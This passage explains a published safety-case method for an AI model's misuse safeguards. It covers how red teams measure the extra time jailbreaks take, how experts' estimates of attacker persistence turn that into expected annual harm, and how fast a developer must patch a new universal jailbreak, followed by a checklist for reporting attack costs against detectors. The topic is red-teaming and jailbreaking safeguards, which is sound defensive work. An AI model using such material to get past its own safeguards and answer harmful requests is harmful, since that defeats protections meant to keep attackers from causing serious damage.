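The developer starts by hiring experts to write a set of harmful requests that covers what a real attacker would need to ask. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them. For each tester, the developer records how many requests the assistant has answered after each hour of work. The developer leaves the testers' accounts open, since bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. A separate test measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the results.

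Next, experts estimate how an attacker's chance of success would grow with time if the assistant had no safeguards. Safeguards stretch this curve. If an attacker would normally make Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the extra time that the red team needed to get r requests answered. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attacker's chance of success depends only on the requests fulfilled, so

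p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_pre is the chance of success without safeguards and p_post is the chance with them.

Finally, experts estimate how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The expected annual harm is

a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, and f(t) describes how many attackers give up after time t. The developer calculates this once with the safeguarded assistant and once with no assistant at all. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (In the paper, the printed formula for the case with no assistant uses the curve for the assistant without safeguards, but the definitions make the intended curve clear.)

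As a simplified example, suppose 100 people a year attempt some crime, and those who finish the attempt have a 30% chance of success. With an unsafeguarded assistant, finishing takes 20 days and 40% of people persist that long, so there are 12 successes a year. Safeguards raise the time from 20 days to 80. If 5% of people persist that long, successes fall to 1.5 a year, but if 30% do, they fall only to 9.

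The safeguards multiply the time by four in both cases, but they prevent most of the crimes in one and only a quarter in the other. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs information about how persistent attackers are, which a more precise measurement of the work factor wouldn't provide. In the safety case, this information comes from experts' estimates. The same calculation would work for an image detector, with evading examples in place of fulfilled requests.

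#### Time to respond

Someone may find a new jailbreak after release, so the developer keeps the red team working and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month of finding it. The developer can improve the safeguards or, if that fails, restrict access to the assistant.

To check whether a one-month response is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to rise above the threshold, because attackers still needed time to carry out the rest of their plans. A month would therefore be fast enough if the developer learned of the jailbreak within the first two months.

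The simulation assumes the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try. A widely publicised one might, which would leave the developer less time. If an attacker could do serious harm within a few days of finding a jailbreak, a month would be far too slow. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks an open problem. They also describe their calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and warn that making every estimate pessimistic could lead to constant false warnings.

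As with any measured work factor, a real attacker may find a faster method than the red team did. In the safety case, testers are therefore paid for success, given at least the information and resources a novice would have, and allowed to use jailbreaks published by others. These measures make it more likely that the developer will hear of a faster method early, but don't guarantee it.

### What an evaluation should report

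Meyers and colleagues argue that evaluations should measure the time an attack takes as well as the accuracy it leaves. For a work factor to be useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a detector, the evaluation needs to include:

- **Both costs.** Give the cheapest known cost with and without the detector, along with the unit, the hardware and any prices used.
- **Success at different budgets.** Plot the success rate against the budget for both systems, and include censored runs.
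- **The attacker's task.** State the attacker's access to the system, the perturbation limit, and whether they need a particular image or a particular wrong label.
- **Fixed and marginal costs.** Separate the work of developing the attack from the cost of each further evading example, and say whether the attack code is public.
- **The search for cheaper attacks.** List the attacks tried, who designed them and how long they spent, with the date.
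- **The defender's costs.** Give the false-positive rate used in the test, the extra computation per input, and the time and cost of retraining.
- **Detection and repair.** Say how the defender would learn of a new attack and how long a correction would take.

The attacker's gain depends on where the detector is used, so the evaluation can't measure it. A company deploying the detector has to estimate that gain, along with the number of likely attackers and the harm each success would do. For example, an evaluation might show that evasion costs $1 per image instead of one cent, after $10,000 of development work, with a 90% success rate against a detector set to a 1% false-positive rate. A company that expects spam worth five cents a picture could conclude that the known attack would be unprofitable, while a bank that expects $1,000 frauds could conclude that an attacker would recover the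 development cost after 11 successful frauds.
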